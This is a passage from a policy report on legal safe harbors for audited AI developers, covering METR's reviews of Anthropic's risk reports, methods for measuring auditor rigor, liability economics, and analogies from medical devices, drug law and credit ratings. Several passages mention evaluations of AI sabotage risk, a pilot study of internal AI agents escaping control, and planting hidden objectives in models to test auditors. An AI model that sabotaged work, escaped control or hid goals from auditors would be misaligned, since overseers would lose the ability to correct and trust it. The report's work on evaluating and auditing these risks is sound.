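A safe harbor that requires "an audit" without specifying a level would therefore protect a developer based on a level 1 examination, in which the auditor cannot rule out being misled. The prospect of legal protection also gives the developer a reason to mislead the auditor. A legislature could require a higher level for stronger protection, but today it could not require more than level 2.

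Some of the paper's many contributors have a stake in the subject, including Dean Ball, whose plan for a safe harbor appeared earlier, and three METR staff members. The paper counts one of METR's reviews among the first level 1 audits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

That review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument. It acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review, the weakness that defines level 1.

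METR has since become more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. An auditor that only checked whether Anthropic had carried out the survey would have missed these problems.

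In November METR published two more documents after a much deeper investigation. The first, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

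*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the source of this disagreement. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor would have needed the private version to show how much doubt the public wording left out.

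The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the data covered the training of models, the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

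METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The estimate depended a good deal on method. On an index of benchmark scores, METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Two competent auditors could therefore have reported quite different numbers from the same data.

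Readers can't settle the matter for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But if a developer used a review like this in court, the injured person's lawyers could not test the review's main conclusion without obtaining the redacted material.

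The company could also narrow the investigation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had refused payment, but it was still not fully independent. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of its team a job, which that person declined, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

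Anthropic received no safe harbor in return for any of these reviews, and METR's criticisms show that an outside evaluator can be demanding without one. But Anthropic invited the scrutiny, which a company with more to hide might not do. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced expanded access for a METR team, similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and office space, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

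For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified in the text. Such a statement takes little effort to write and helps a court or regulator judge how far to trust the published version. A legislature could require one in every audit that earns legal protection.

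### Measuring the auditor

A government that accredits auditors needs to know which of them are rigorous. It cannot observe this directly, because a defect that an auditor misses usually stays hidden. It also has to distinguish an auditor's ability to find defects from its willingness to report them. An auditor that finds 80 percent of serious defects but reports only half of those has a rigor of 40 percent. Better tests would raise the share it finds, but the share it reports depends on its incentives.

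The easiest number to collect is the failure rate, the share of audits that end without a certificate. An auditor that never fails anyone deserves suspicion, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the clients' systems were.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a serious defect | 20 | 60 |
| Share of those defects found and reported | 90% | 30% |
| Systems that fail | 18 | 18 |
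| Defective systems that receive a certificate | 2 | 42 |

A and B have the same failure rate, although B has certified 42 defective systems and A only two. The rate can also make a good auditor look lenient. Autischer and his colleagues repaired their system until it met the criteria, and an auditor whose clients do the same may find many defects but fail almost no systems. A supervisor should therefore also count the defects developers fixed during an audit.

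The supervisor could expose auditor B with back-checks, in which a second, independent inspector examines a sample of audited cases to test the first auditor's report. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If the supervisor picked ten of B's certified systems at random, about five would have a serious defect, while a sample of ten from A would probably contain none. But the second inspector has to be able to find those defects. If it runs the same tests as B, it will probably miss the same defects and agree with B. The two inspectors may also disagree only because the developer updated the system between inspections. The supervisor would therefore need the developer to keep a copy of the version the first auditor saw, and would have to give the second inspector the same access the first auditor had.

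A supervisor can calculate an auditor's detection rate by planting defects, because it then knows what the auditor should find. It might arrange for a developer to submit a system with a known flaw, or train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask auditors to discover it. The number of trials limits how precise the estimated rate is. If an auditor finds 15 of 20 planted defects, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

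Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones, because someone had to think of them first. If the auditor knows it is being tested, the result shows its skill but reveals little about whether it would report the same defect in a paying client's system. To test whether it would, the auditor must believe the client is real, so the developer has to cooperate with the supervisor and keep the test secret.

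Where the standard sets a numerical limit, the supervisor can check whether results cluster just inside it. Suppose a system may give harmful answers to at most 1 percent of test questions. If forty systems score between 0.9 and 1 percent and only three score between 1 and 1.1 percent, someone may be adjusting the results. But developers may also have improved their systems just enough to pass, which is legitimate, or they may have repeated the test until they passed. A system with a 30 percent chance of passing on each attempt has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five. Retesting the forty systems on new questions would help separate these explanations, since systems that had improved should mostly pass again. This method does not work where auditors give only a written opinion, as METR does on many questions.

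The public cares most about harm, so a supervisor would also want to compare incidents among certified and uncertified systems. The comparison has to adjust for usage, because a system with a hundred times as many users will probably cause more accidents even if it is safer. It also has to adjust for which developers apply. If careful developers are more likely to seek certification, certified systems will cause fewer incidents even when the auditors do nothing, while a good auditor may look ineffective if most applicants are risky developers.

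Many incidents come to light through lawsuits, so if a safe harbor stops victims of certified systems from suing, those systems may appear safer simply because fewer people have a reason to come forward. The supervisor would need incident reports that don't depend on litigation. Even with perfect reporting, it would learn little about the risk of catastrophe for years. If fifty certified systems ran for a year without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as about 6 percent per system per year.

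Finally, a supervisor can record which developers change auditors after a bad result, and whether the next auditor passes them. If developers regularly fail with one auditor and soon get a certificate from another without fixing anything, the second auditor is probably more lenient. A single switch proves little, since the developer may have wanted a lower price or an auditor who knew more about its type of system. The record also doesn't identify developers that chose the lenient auditor from the start. To catch those that leave before a bad result becomes official, the supervisor would have to require auditors to report every engagement when it begins.

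## How legal protection changes the care a developer takes

Legal protection changes how much a developer spends on making an AI system safe, even before an auditor examines it. Economists call this spending "care". It includes the cost of tests and safeguards, and the income lost when the developer delays a release to fix a defect.

Supporters of protection expect it to raise care, since a company has to meet a standard to earn it. ALEC (2009), an association that promotes model bills to conservative state legislators, called such rules "powerful tools for creating proper incentives". Courts have usually feared that protection would reduce care. The Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards* explains that judges refused to treat compliance with a standard as a complete defense, apparently because they thought producers safe from lawsuits would stop looking for improvements. In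 a simple model, protection can raise care among some kinds of developers and reduce it among others.

### A developer's choice of care

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out the standard model, which he published in final form the next year. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h, and it is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company minimizes a different sum:

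x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

q is the chance that a victim sues, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a company can't pay more than it has. If every victim sues and the company can always pay, the two sums are equal and the company takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose an accident with an AI system would cause harm of 100, and the developer can choose among three levels of care. Basic care costs 1 and leaves a 10 percent risk of an accident. Standard care, the level the certificate requires, costs 3 and leaves a 5 percent risk. High care costs 6 and leaves a 1 percent risk. The table shows the cost of care plus the damages the developer can expect to pay.

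| Care | Full liability | Full protection | Assets of 30, no protection | Assets of 30, full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| High | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |

Under full liability, the developer chooses high care because it has the lowest total cost, 7. Full protection makes standard care the cheapest choice, so the developer takes less care and the risk of an accident rises from 1 percent to 5 percent.

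Partial protection can have the same effect. If it removes a share s of liability once care reaches the standard, standard care costs the developer 3 + 5(1 − s) and high care costs 6 + (1 − s). High care is cheaper only if s is below 0.25. Before liability, high care costs 3 more than standard care, and it prevents 4 of expected harm. The extra care is therefore no longer worthwhile for the developer once the law removes liability for more than a quarter of that harm.

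A developer with assets of only 30 can't lose more than that however much harm it does, so without protection it picks basic care. Full protection gives it a reason to spend 3 on meeting the standard, which cuts its accident risk from 10 percent to 5. The rule therefore makes this developer more careful, although it makes a rich one less careful. Repeating the calculation for other levels of assets shows that protection is useful only within a narrow range.

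| Developer's assets | Care without protection | Care with full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Basic | Basic |
| 20 to 40 | Basic | Standard |
| 40 to 75 | Standard | Standard |
| Over 75 | High | Standard |

A developer with assets under 20 has so little to lose that even full protection isn't worth the cost of meeting the standard. A developer with assets between 40 and 75 takes the same care with or without protection, so protection only takes compensation away from victims.

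The form of partial protection also matters for a poor developer. If a law halved damages to 50, a developer with 30 still couldn't pay the full award, so meeting the standard would gain it nothing. Damages would have to fall below 20 before standard care became the cheaper choice. A rule that defeated some claims entirely would have the same effect once it defeated more than a third of them, because the developer would gain from every claim that failed.

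A low chance of being sued has much the same effect as low assets. If only three victims in ten can trace their injury to the system, a developer with assets of 100 faces the same expected costs as one with assets of 30. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that compensation is often partial when accidents kill or seriously injure people, which is another reason liability alone may not produce enough care.

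### Which AI developers are too poor to pay

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets can't cover the damages it might owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof. He also lists other reasons a company may take too little care, such as a race for market share, overconfident founders, or the expectation that the government would rescue it after a disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes.

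Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the accident. A large AI company could pay the damages for one pedestrian's death many times over, but perhaps not for a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid. A small start-up might be unable to pay for either. The argument from limited assets therefore supports protection for small developers or for very large harms, the cases in which liability affects care least.

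Ball's variant with a $500 million threshold does nearly the reverse for a large company. Its full shield would remove liability only for damage that such a company could pay for, which is where liability works best on this model.

The law can also improve a poor developer's care without offering protection. If it required standard care and left liability in place, the developer with assets of 30 would have to meet the standard, while the rich developer would still choose high care. Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, unless lawsuits are so unlikely, or assets so small, that liability adds nothing. A safe harbor makes more sense where a legislature can't or won't make the standard compulsory.

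### Why a minimum standard becomes a ceiling

Combining regulation with liability also affects where a legislature should set the standard. In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which companies are dangerous. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each company to spend about $86 on care. If the companies also face liability, have assets of $80,000 and have a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. Only the least dangerous companies need this standard, since fear of liability makes the others spend more than it requires.

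On those figures, a company that could cause $100,000 of harm would spend about $89. If meeting the $70 standard ended its liability, it would spend $70 and be more than six times as likely to have an accident. The standard was adequate as a minimum but is too low for a company that has no reason to exceed it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this objection to SB 813 in 2025. It wrote that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, would have set a floor for AI safety, while SB 813 set a ceiling by requiring developers to do just enough to keep their certificates. The problem is likely to arise whenever a safe harbor is based on an existing standard, because the people who write minimum standards usually expect courts to remain free to require more.

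### When the developer cannot predict the court

In Shavell's model, a company that is sued pays for any harm it caused, however careful it was. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen modeled negligence instead in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), and assumed that a company can't be sure in advance how much care a court will require.

In this model, a company chooses a level of care x to minimize C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that a court will find that care insufficient. Extra care reduces the harm the company may have to pay for and makes a finding of negligence less likely. If the company has a good idea of what the court will require, a little extra care can free it from liability altogether, so it may spend more than the added safety is worth. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes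 its chances in court, and it tends to spend too little.

The earlier example shows the second case. Suppose a court will always accept high care but might reject standard care. Standard care then has an expected cost of 3 plus 5 times the probability of rejection, while high care costs 6. The developer chooses high care only if it thinks the court is more than 60 percent likely to reject standard care, so at even odds it chooses standard care.

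This bears on Ball's complaint that unpredictable juries are a poor way to govern AI. If developers expect juries to demand more than is reasonable, they will take too much care, and a safe harbor could spare them wasteful precautions. But Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty about the legal standard, and frontier AI seems similar. Their model predicts too little care when uncertainty is that great. A minimum standard would help, but they assume a company that meets it can still be liable. They too conclude that the standard should then be below the ideal level of care, so meeting it is a poor reason to end a company's liability.

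### What the model leaves out

These models assume that the developer chooses its level of care once, but in practice it keeps learning about its system after the audit. Suppose a new round of tests would cost 0.5 and has a one in five chance of revealing a flaw that is cheap to fix and would otherwise cause expected harm of 10. A developer with full liability runs the tests because it expects them to reduce its liability by 2. A fully protected developer would pay for the tests and save nothing. The California committee predicted that a certified developer would have "little economic reason to continuously assess emerging risks".

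An exception for recklessness can make this worse. A developer, like the fleet company in the committee's self-driving example, may be safer in court if it never looks for problems. The exception works better if the certificate also requires the developer to keep testing and to report what it finds.

The models also leave out what the public learns from lawsuits. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a regulator checks companies whether or not they have done harm, while a court examines only those that have. Courts therefore handle fewer cases and should examine each in more detail. If one certified system in a hundred causes an accident, society could spend a hundred times as much on each court case as on each audit, for the same total. Lawyers with that budget can find documents that an auditor never asked for.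 A safe harbor that stops these cases removes one of the few detailed checks on the auditor.

Finally, suppose the auditor catches a developer with basic care only some of the time, rather than always as in the example so far, and that a developer it catches gets no protection. The developer with assets of 30 then chooses standard care only if the auditor's chance of catching basic care is above two thirds. For the developer that can pay in full, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Below that, full protection lowers this developer's care from high to basic and raises the expected harm from 1 to 10.

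Both developers would take less care if failing an audit had no consequences. A developer that could repair its system and reapply would do best to start with basic care and pay for the improvement only if the auditor noticed the shortfall.

### Medical devices

The closest large-scale test of such a shield comes from American medical devices. *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (Rabin and Picard, 2019) explains that before 1976 the federal government only policed devices for adulteration and misbranding after they had reached the market. Congress then gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to review devices in advance and barred states from imposing requirements that differed from federal ones. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* notes that the FDA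 could exempt some stricter state rules.

In two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic, the Supreme Court decided whether FDA review of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA had cleared a pacemaker part because it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court let the patient's claims proceed because the FDA had only compared the part with an older one and had not established that it was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the FDA had given a heart catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Court blocked the claims, noting that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours on the kind of review in *Lohr*.

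According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the 8 to 1 ruling bars claims of negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labeling, as well as claims that don't depend on carelessness, when they rest on state requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which accuse the manufacturer of breaking a state rule that matches a federal one.

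Together, the two cases tie legal protection to the depth of the examination, with substantial protection after a long review and none after a quick comparison. A safe harbor for AI could do the same. The reviewer in these cases, though, is a government agency that doesn't have to compete for clients.

Such protection can continue even after a manufacturer has corrected a defect in a newer version of its product. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes a later case in which a manufacturer had won approval for a new version of a device that corrected a short circuit. The plaintiff argued that the company should have stopped selling the old version. The court disagreed because the approval of the new version had not withdrawn the approval of the old one. Only the FDA could do that, after giving the manufacturer notice and a hearing. An AI developer with a permanent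 certificate could likewise keep its protection for an old model after releasing a safer one.

A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) reports that lawsuits over devices with premarket approval declined after the 2008 *Riegel* ruling. It also reports that litigation discourages companies from introducing new products, and that the ruling prevented this for the approved devices. The research measured safety by reports of injuries and malfunctions and by patents that addressed safety problems, and it found that litigation appears to push companies toward safer devices. If so, the ruling protected innovation but made devices somewhat less safe.

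*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Manufacturers apparently responded to their reduced liability. That could be good for patients if lawsuits had been keeping useful but risky devices off the market, and bad if companies simply tolerated more danger. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability having shifted from manufacturers to them. A hospital or business that uses a certified AI system could face the same shift if only the developer has protection.

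*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase overall, and they declined for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced more liability. Rogers reads this as a sign that standards and liability after a product's release can replace review beforehand. The findings suggest that liability helped keep devices safe, at least those that engineers understood well.

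These measures of safety are rough. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* warns that the FDA's database of injuries may be incomplete and inaccurate, and that problems are found more often in widely used devices. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, after major safety concerns but never formally recalled it. The studies make a reasonable case that liability affects the care manufacturers take, but they can't show how many patients *Riegel* helped or harmed.

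### Drugs in Michigan

According to the Mackinac Center, Michigan's 1978 product liability law let juries consider compliance with standards but did not make it a defense. California's SB 813 now treats an audit the same way. Michigan went much further for medicines in 1995, when it barred patients from winning product liability claims against a drug company if the FDA had approved the drug and the company had followed the terms of that approval.

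The law made an exception for companies that had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud, which made it largely unusable. A safe harbor for AI could have the same weakness if it removed protection only after a regulator had found that the developer misled its auditor. Injured people would have the strongest reason to uncover the deception but no way to raise it in court themselves.

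Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal in December 2023, too late for the many Michigan patients who had blamed the painkiller Vioxx for their heart attacks.

Michigan's law probably had little effect on how much care drug companies took, because they sell the same pills across the country and Michigan has only about 3 percent of the American population. In the earlier example, a rich developer took less care only when protection removed at least a quarter of its liability. Protection in one small state can therefore take away residents' claims without making products noticeably safer or more dangerous. Even California has only about 12 percent of the population, so the effect of a state safe harbor on a nationally sold AI system would depend heavily on how many other states copied it.

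### Protection for anti-terrorism technology

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because it feared that companies would not sell security products if one terrorist attack could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and can grant two kinds of protection, both limited to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. Certification requires a further review of whether the product is safe and will work as intended. It gives the seller a presumption of a complete defense, which a plaintiff can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

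The act handles the problem of limited assets better than immunity would, because the insurance gives victims of a designated product some money to claim. It also gives the seller a strong reason to tell the reviewer the truth. It may also do good by keeping products on the market, a benefit the care model leaves out because in that model the company always sells. If fear of lawsuits would otherwise stop a company from offering a useful detector, protection could save lives even while reducing the care the company takes with each one.

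There is little evidence on how the act has affected the care developers take, because few attacks have involved protected products. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the act barred claims against it because its security contractor had a certification. MGM agreed in 2019 to settle for up to $800 million, before a court had ruled on the argument.

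### Cybersecurity programs

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is closer to what many AI companies would face every day. It gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims that inadequate security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must maintain and follow a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to update its program. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a narrower one that year that only limits punitive damages.

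Ohio doesn't require a certificate or an outside auditor. The business has to prove in court that it met the framework, so the court can still examine its security, whereas the March 2025 version of SB 813 closes a certified developer's care to that examination. A lenient auditor is therefore much less useful in Ohio. The protection is also less certain, and a business that can't predict whether a court will accept its security program has less reason to invest in one.

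The defense may also be worth little to companies. Many people whose data is stolen never learn which company lost it, and others can't show a loss that a court will compensate. Companies therefore face little liability to begin with, and removing part of it changes little. The defense may not cover claims based on contracts or statutes. There is no good evidence on whether the law made breaches in Ohio rarer.

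### Protection for companies that report their own violations

The best evidence in favor of legal protection comes from a policy that does not require certification. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Under the current version of this audit policy, issued in 2000, a company normally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 days to correct it, and it must take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

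A company that meets every condition does not pay the part of the penalty based on how serious the violation was. If it found the violation by chance instead of through a systematic audit or compliance program, that part falls by 75 percent. In either case, the EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

Requiring a company that reports its own violation to repay what it saved discourages deliberate violations. Suppose a factory saved 10 by not installing a filter and would face a further penalty of 20 for the seriousness of the violation. If it reports itself, it pays 10. If it stays silent and the EPA catches it, it pays 30, so it should report whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is above one third. If the EPA waived the whole 30, the factory would report more readily, but it could also skip the filter on purpose, confess later and keep the 10.

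In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short, a legal scholar, and Michael Toffel, who studies business and the environment, examined how companies responded to the policy. They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Facilities were also more likely to do so where the law gave them immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

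Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, which the improvement seemed to justify. Some of the facilities may have improved anyway, so the result doesn't prove that the promise of lower penalties caused the change.

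*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to show when facilities kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. A voluntary scheme may therefore have the least effect on the companies that most need to change.

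Arlen and Kraakman (1997) supported a similar design in a theoretical comparison of ways to hold companies liable for their employees' wrongdoing. They found that the most widely useful system sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that work to prevent and detect violations. A company that did everything required would still bear some liability. That matches the earlier example, in which the rich developer kept taking high care as long as protection removed less than a quarter of its liability.

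Brundage and colleagues model their safe harbor on rules that reduce penalties or grant immunity for those who find problems through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Their main recommendation would protect auditors and good-faith researchers who follow best practices, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm. They are more cautious about shielding developers, and write that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would give companies "something for nothing". They think the case for a developer shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a system in a way that even best practices could not plausibly have prevented. Ball's shield against liability for misuse is broader, since it would also cover fraud that a negligent developer could have stopped.

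Suppose the developer of the self-driving application discovered after certification that the application missed pedestrians at dusk. Under a rule like the EPA's, the developer could avoid a regulatory penalty by reporting the problem within three weeks and repairing it. A certificate that protected the developer whether or not it took those steps would give it no such reason to run the tests that reveal these problems.

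The EPA's policy reduces government penalties but doesn't stop private lawsuits, so the evidence for it can't show what would happen if a legislature offered the same bargain in tort law. A developer might also fear that its report of a defect would become the best evidence for an injured family suing it. A legislature could respond by limiting punitive damages for defects that a developer had reported and repaired in time, while preserving the family's right to compensation.

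## Credit ratings and certificates bought for their legal effect

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies express it in letters, from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) for the safest bonds down to C or D. Investors call bonds rated BBB (Baa at Moody's) or higher "investment grade" and the rest "speculative grade". For decades American regulators have attached legal consequences to these ratings, much as a safe harbor would to an AI certificate. Researchers can check how accurate the ratings were by counting the bonds that defaulted.

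### How American rules came to depend on ratings

John Moody published his first manual of railroad bond ratings in 1909 and sold it to investors. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) reports that regulators began using ratings in 1931, when they required banks to value lower-rated bonds at current market prices. Five years later the Treasury Department barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. From then on, a rating affected who could buy a bond as well as what buyers thought of it.

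State insurance regulators later tied ratings to capital, the owners' money that absorbs an insurer's losses before its customers suffer. An insurer needs less capital for a highly rated bond, so a high rating makes the bond cheaper to hold even if the rating is wrong. Federal rules extended similar requirements to pension funds in the 1970s, according to Competition Policy International.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did the same for firms that trade securities. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", because otherwise a firm could have set up a friendly agency to rate its own investments. The SEC immediately gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, but published no specific criteria for newcomers. Over the next 25 years only four more agencies gained the status, and mergers and takeovers absorbed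 all four.

Money market funds, which many people use almost like bank accounts, had to keep 97 percent of their securities in the top short-term rating category. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks also had a strong reason to want high ratings on mortgage securities. According to Lawrence White's history for the Mercatus Center, a bank needed capital of 4 percent against ordinary mortgages but only 1.6 percent against privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better.

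On those figures, a bank with $1 billion of mortgages needed $40 million of capital. If someone packaged the same mortgages into securities and an agency rated 90 percent of them AA or better, banks could hold the whole package with $18.4 million of capital, even though the borrowers were no more likely to repay. Every further $10 million that the agency moved into the top grades reduced the required capital by another $240,000.

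Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy to share the agencies' manuals. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, the issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds.

### Regulatory licenses

Economists and legal scholars traditionally attributed the rating agencies' success to their reputation. Investors can't examine every borrower, so they rely on an agency that has been right before. An agency that gave undeserved ratings would lose investors' trust and then its business.

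The legal scholar Frank Partnoy offered a different explanation in 1999. He called a rating that gives access to a market a "regulatory license". A fund that may hold only highly rated securities needs the rating even if it learns nothing new from it. In this report's terms, such a rating has legal value but no information value, and an agency can still sell it to borrowers who want the fund's money.

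Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, points out that rating was a small and not very profitable business before regulators relied on it. He argues that as references to ratings multiplied from the mid-1970s, the recognized agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative. Other scholars disputed this, noting that lower-rated bonds do default more often. Partnoy replies that anyone with a financial data subscription could produce ratings that passed this test by watching bond prices and reading the news. He thinks a useful rating has to tell investors something that prices don't already show.

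### When rigor stops paying

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) presents a theoretical model of how the legal value of ratings can weaken an agency's incentive to investigate. In the model, borrowers pay the agency, which decides how much to spend on learning about them and which ratings to publish. If regulation favors highly rated securities strongly enough, the agency earns more by giving up its investigations and giving out high ratings. This can happen even when investors know the ratings are uninformative, because they may still pay more for a bond with the regulatory advantage.

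A simplified version with AI audits shows where the threshold comes from. A rigorous audit costs the auditor 2 per applicant, and 60 percent of applicants pass. The certificate of a rigorous auditor has an information value of 5, plus a legal value of r. A lax auditor spends nothing and passes everyone, but its certificate is worth only r because customers learn nothing from it. If developers pay the full value of a certificate and pay nothing when they fail, the two ways of working earn the following per applicant:

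| Legal value (r) | Rigorous auditor: 0.6(5 + r) − 2 | Lax auditor: r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |

A rigorous auditor earns more than a lax one only while r is below 2.5. Each extra unit of legal value adds a full unit to the lax auditor's income but only 0.6 to the rigorous auditor's, because the rigorous auditor turns away 40 percent of its applicants and can't charge them for that value.

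The threshold depends heavily on how many systems deserve to pass. If 90 percent do, the rigorous auditor loses little by being strict, and rigor remains the better strategy until r reaches 25. If only half do, the threshold falls to 1. Legal protection therefore damages audits most in fields where serious defects are common, which is also where rigorous audits would prevent the most harm. Higher audit costs also reduce the advantage of rigor. If an audit cost 3 per applicant instead of 2, the rigorous auditor in the first example would have no advantage even without a safe harbor.

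The example assumes that the legal value is equal for good and bad systems, that the rigorous auditor makes no mistakes, that customers can tell which auditor is lax, and that developers don't know in advance whether they will pass. If customers couldn't tell, a lax auditor could sell certificates to everyone for 5 + r until its reputation collapsed, and rigor would depend on how much it feared that collapse. A developer that already knew its system was defective would prefer the lax auditor at any r above zero.

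The most important assumption is that lax certificates bring legal protection. Suppose that a supervisor back-checks certified systems and cancels some of the lax auditor's certificates, so developers expect only a share q of those certificates to protect them. The lax auditor can then charge only q × r, and rigor is more profitable when 1 + 0.6r exceeds q × r. At q = 0.8, the legal value r below which rigor is more profitable rises from 2.5 to 5. If q is 0.6 or less, rigor is more profitable however large the legal value becomes.

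With this change, legal protection can create a market for rigorous audits. If the information value were only 3, a rigorous auditor would lose money without a safe harbor, because 60 percent of 3 is less than the audit's cost of 2. If a safe harbor adds a legal value of 1 and the law honors only a fifth of lax certificates, the rigorous auditor earns 0.4 per applicant and the lax one earns 0.2.

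Merely weakening the protection, as California did, doesn't have this effect, because it lowers r for both auditors. Legal value can either help or harm in the original model too. Opp and colleagues found that rules favoring highly rated securities always increase their number, but that a moderate regulatory advantage can make ratings either more or less informative.

### Evidence that legal recognition has a price

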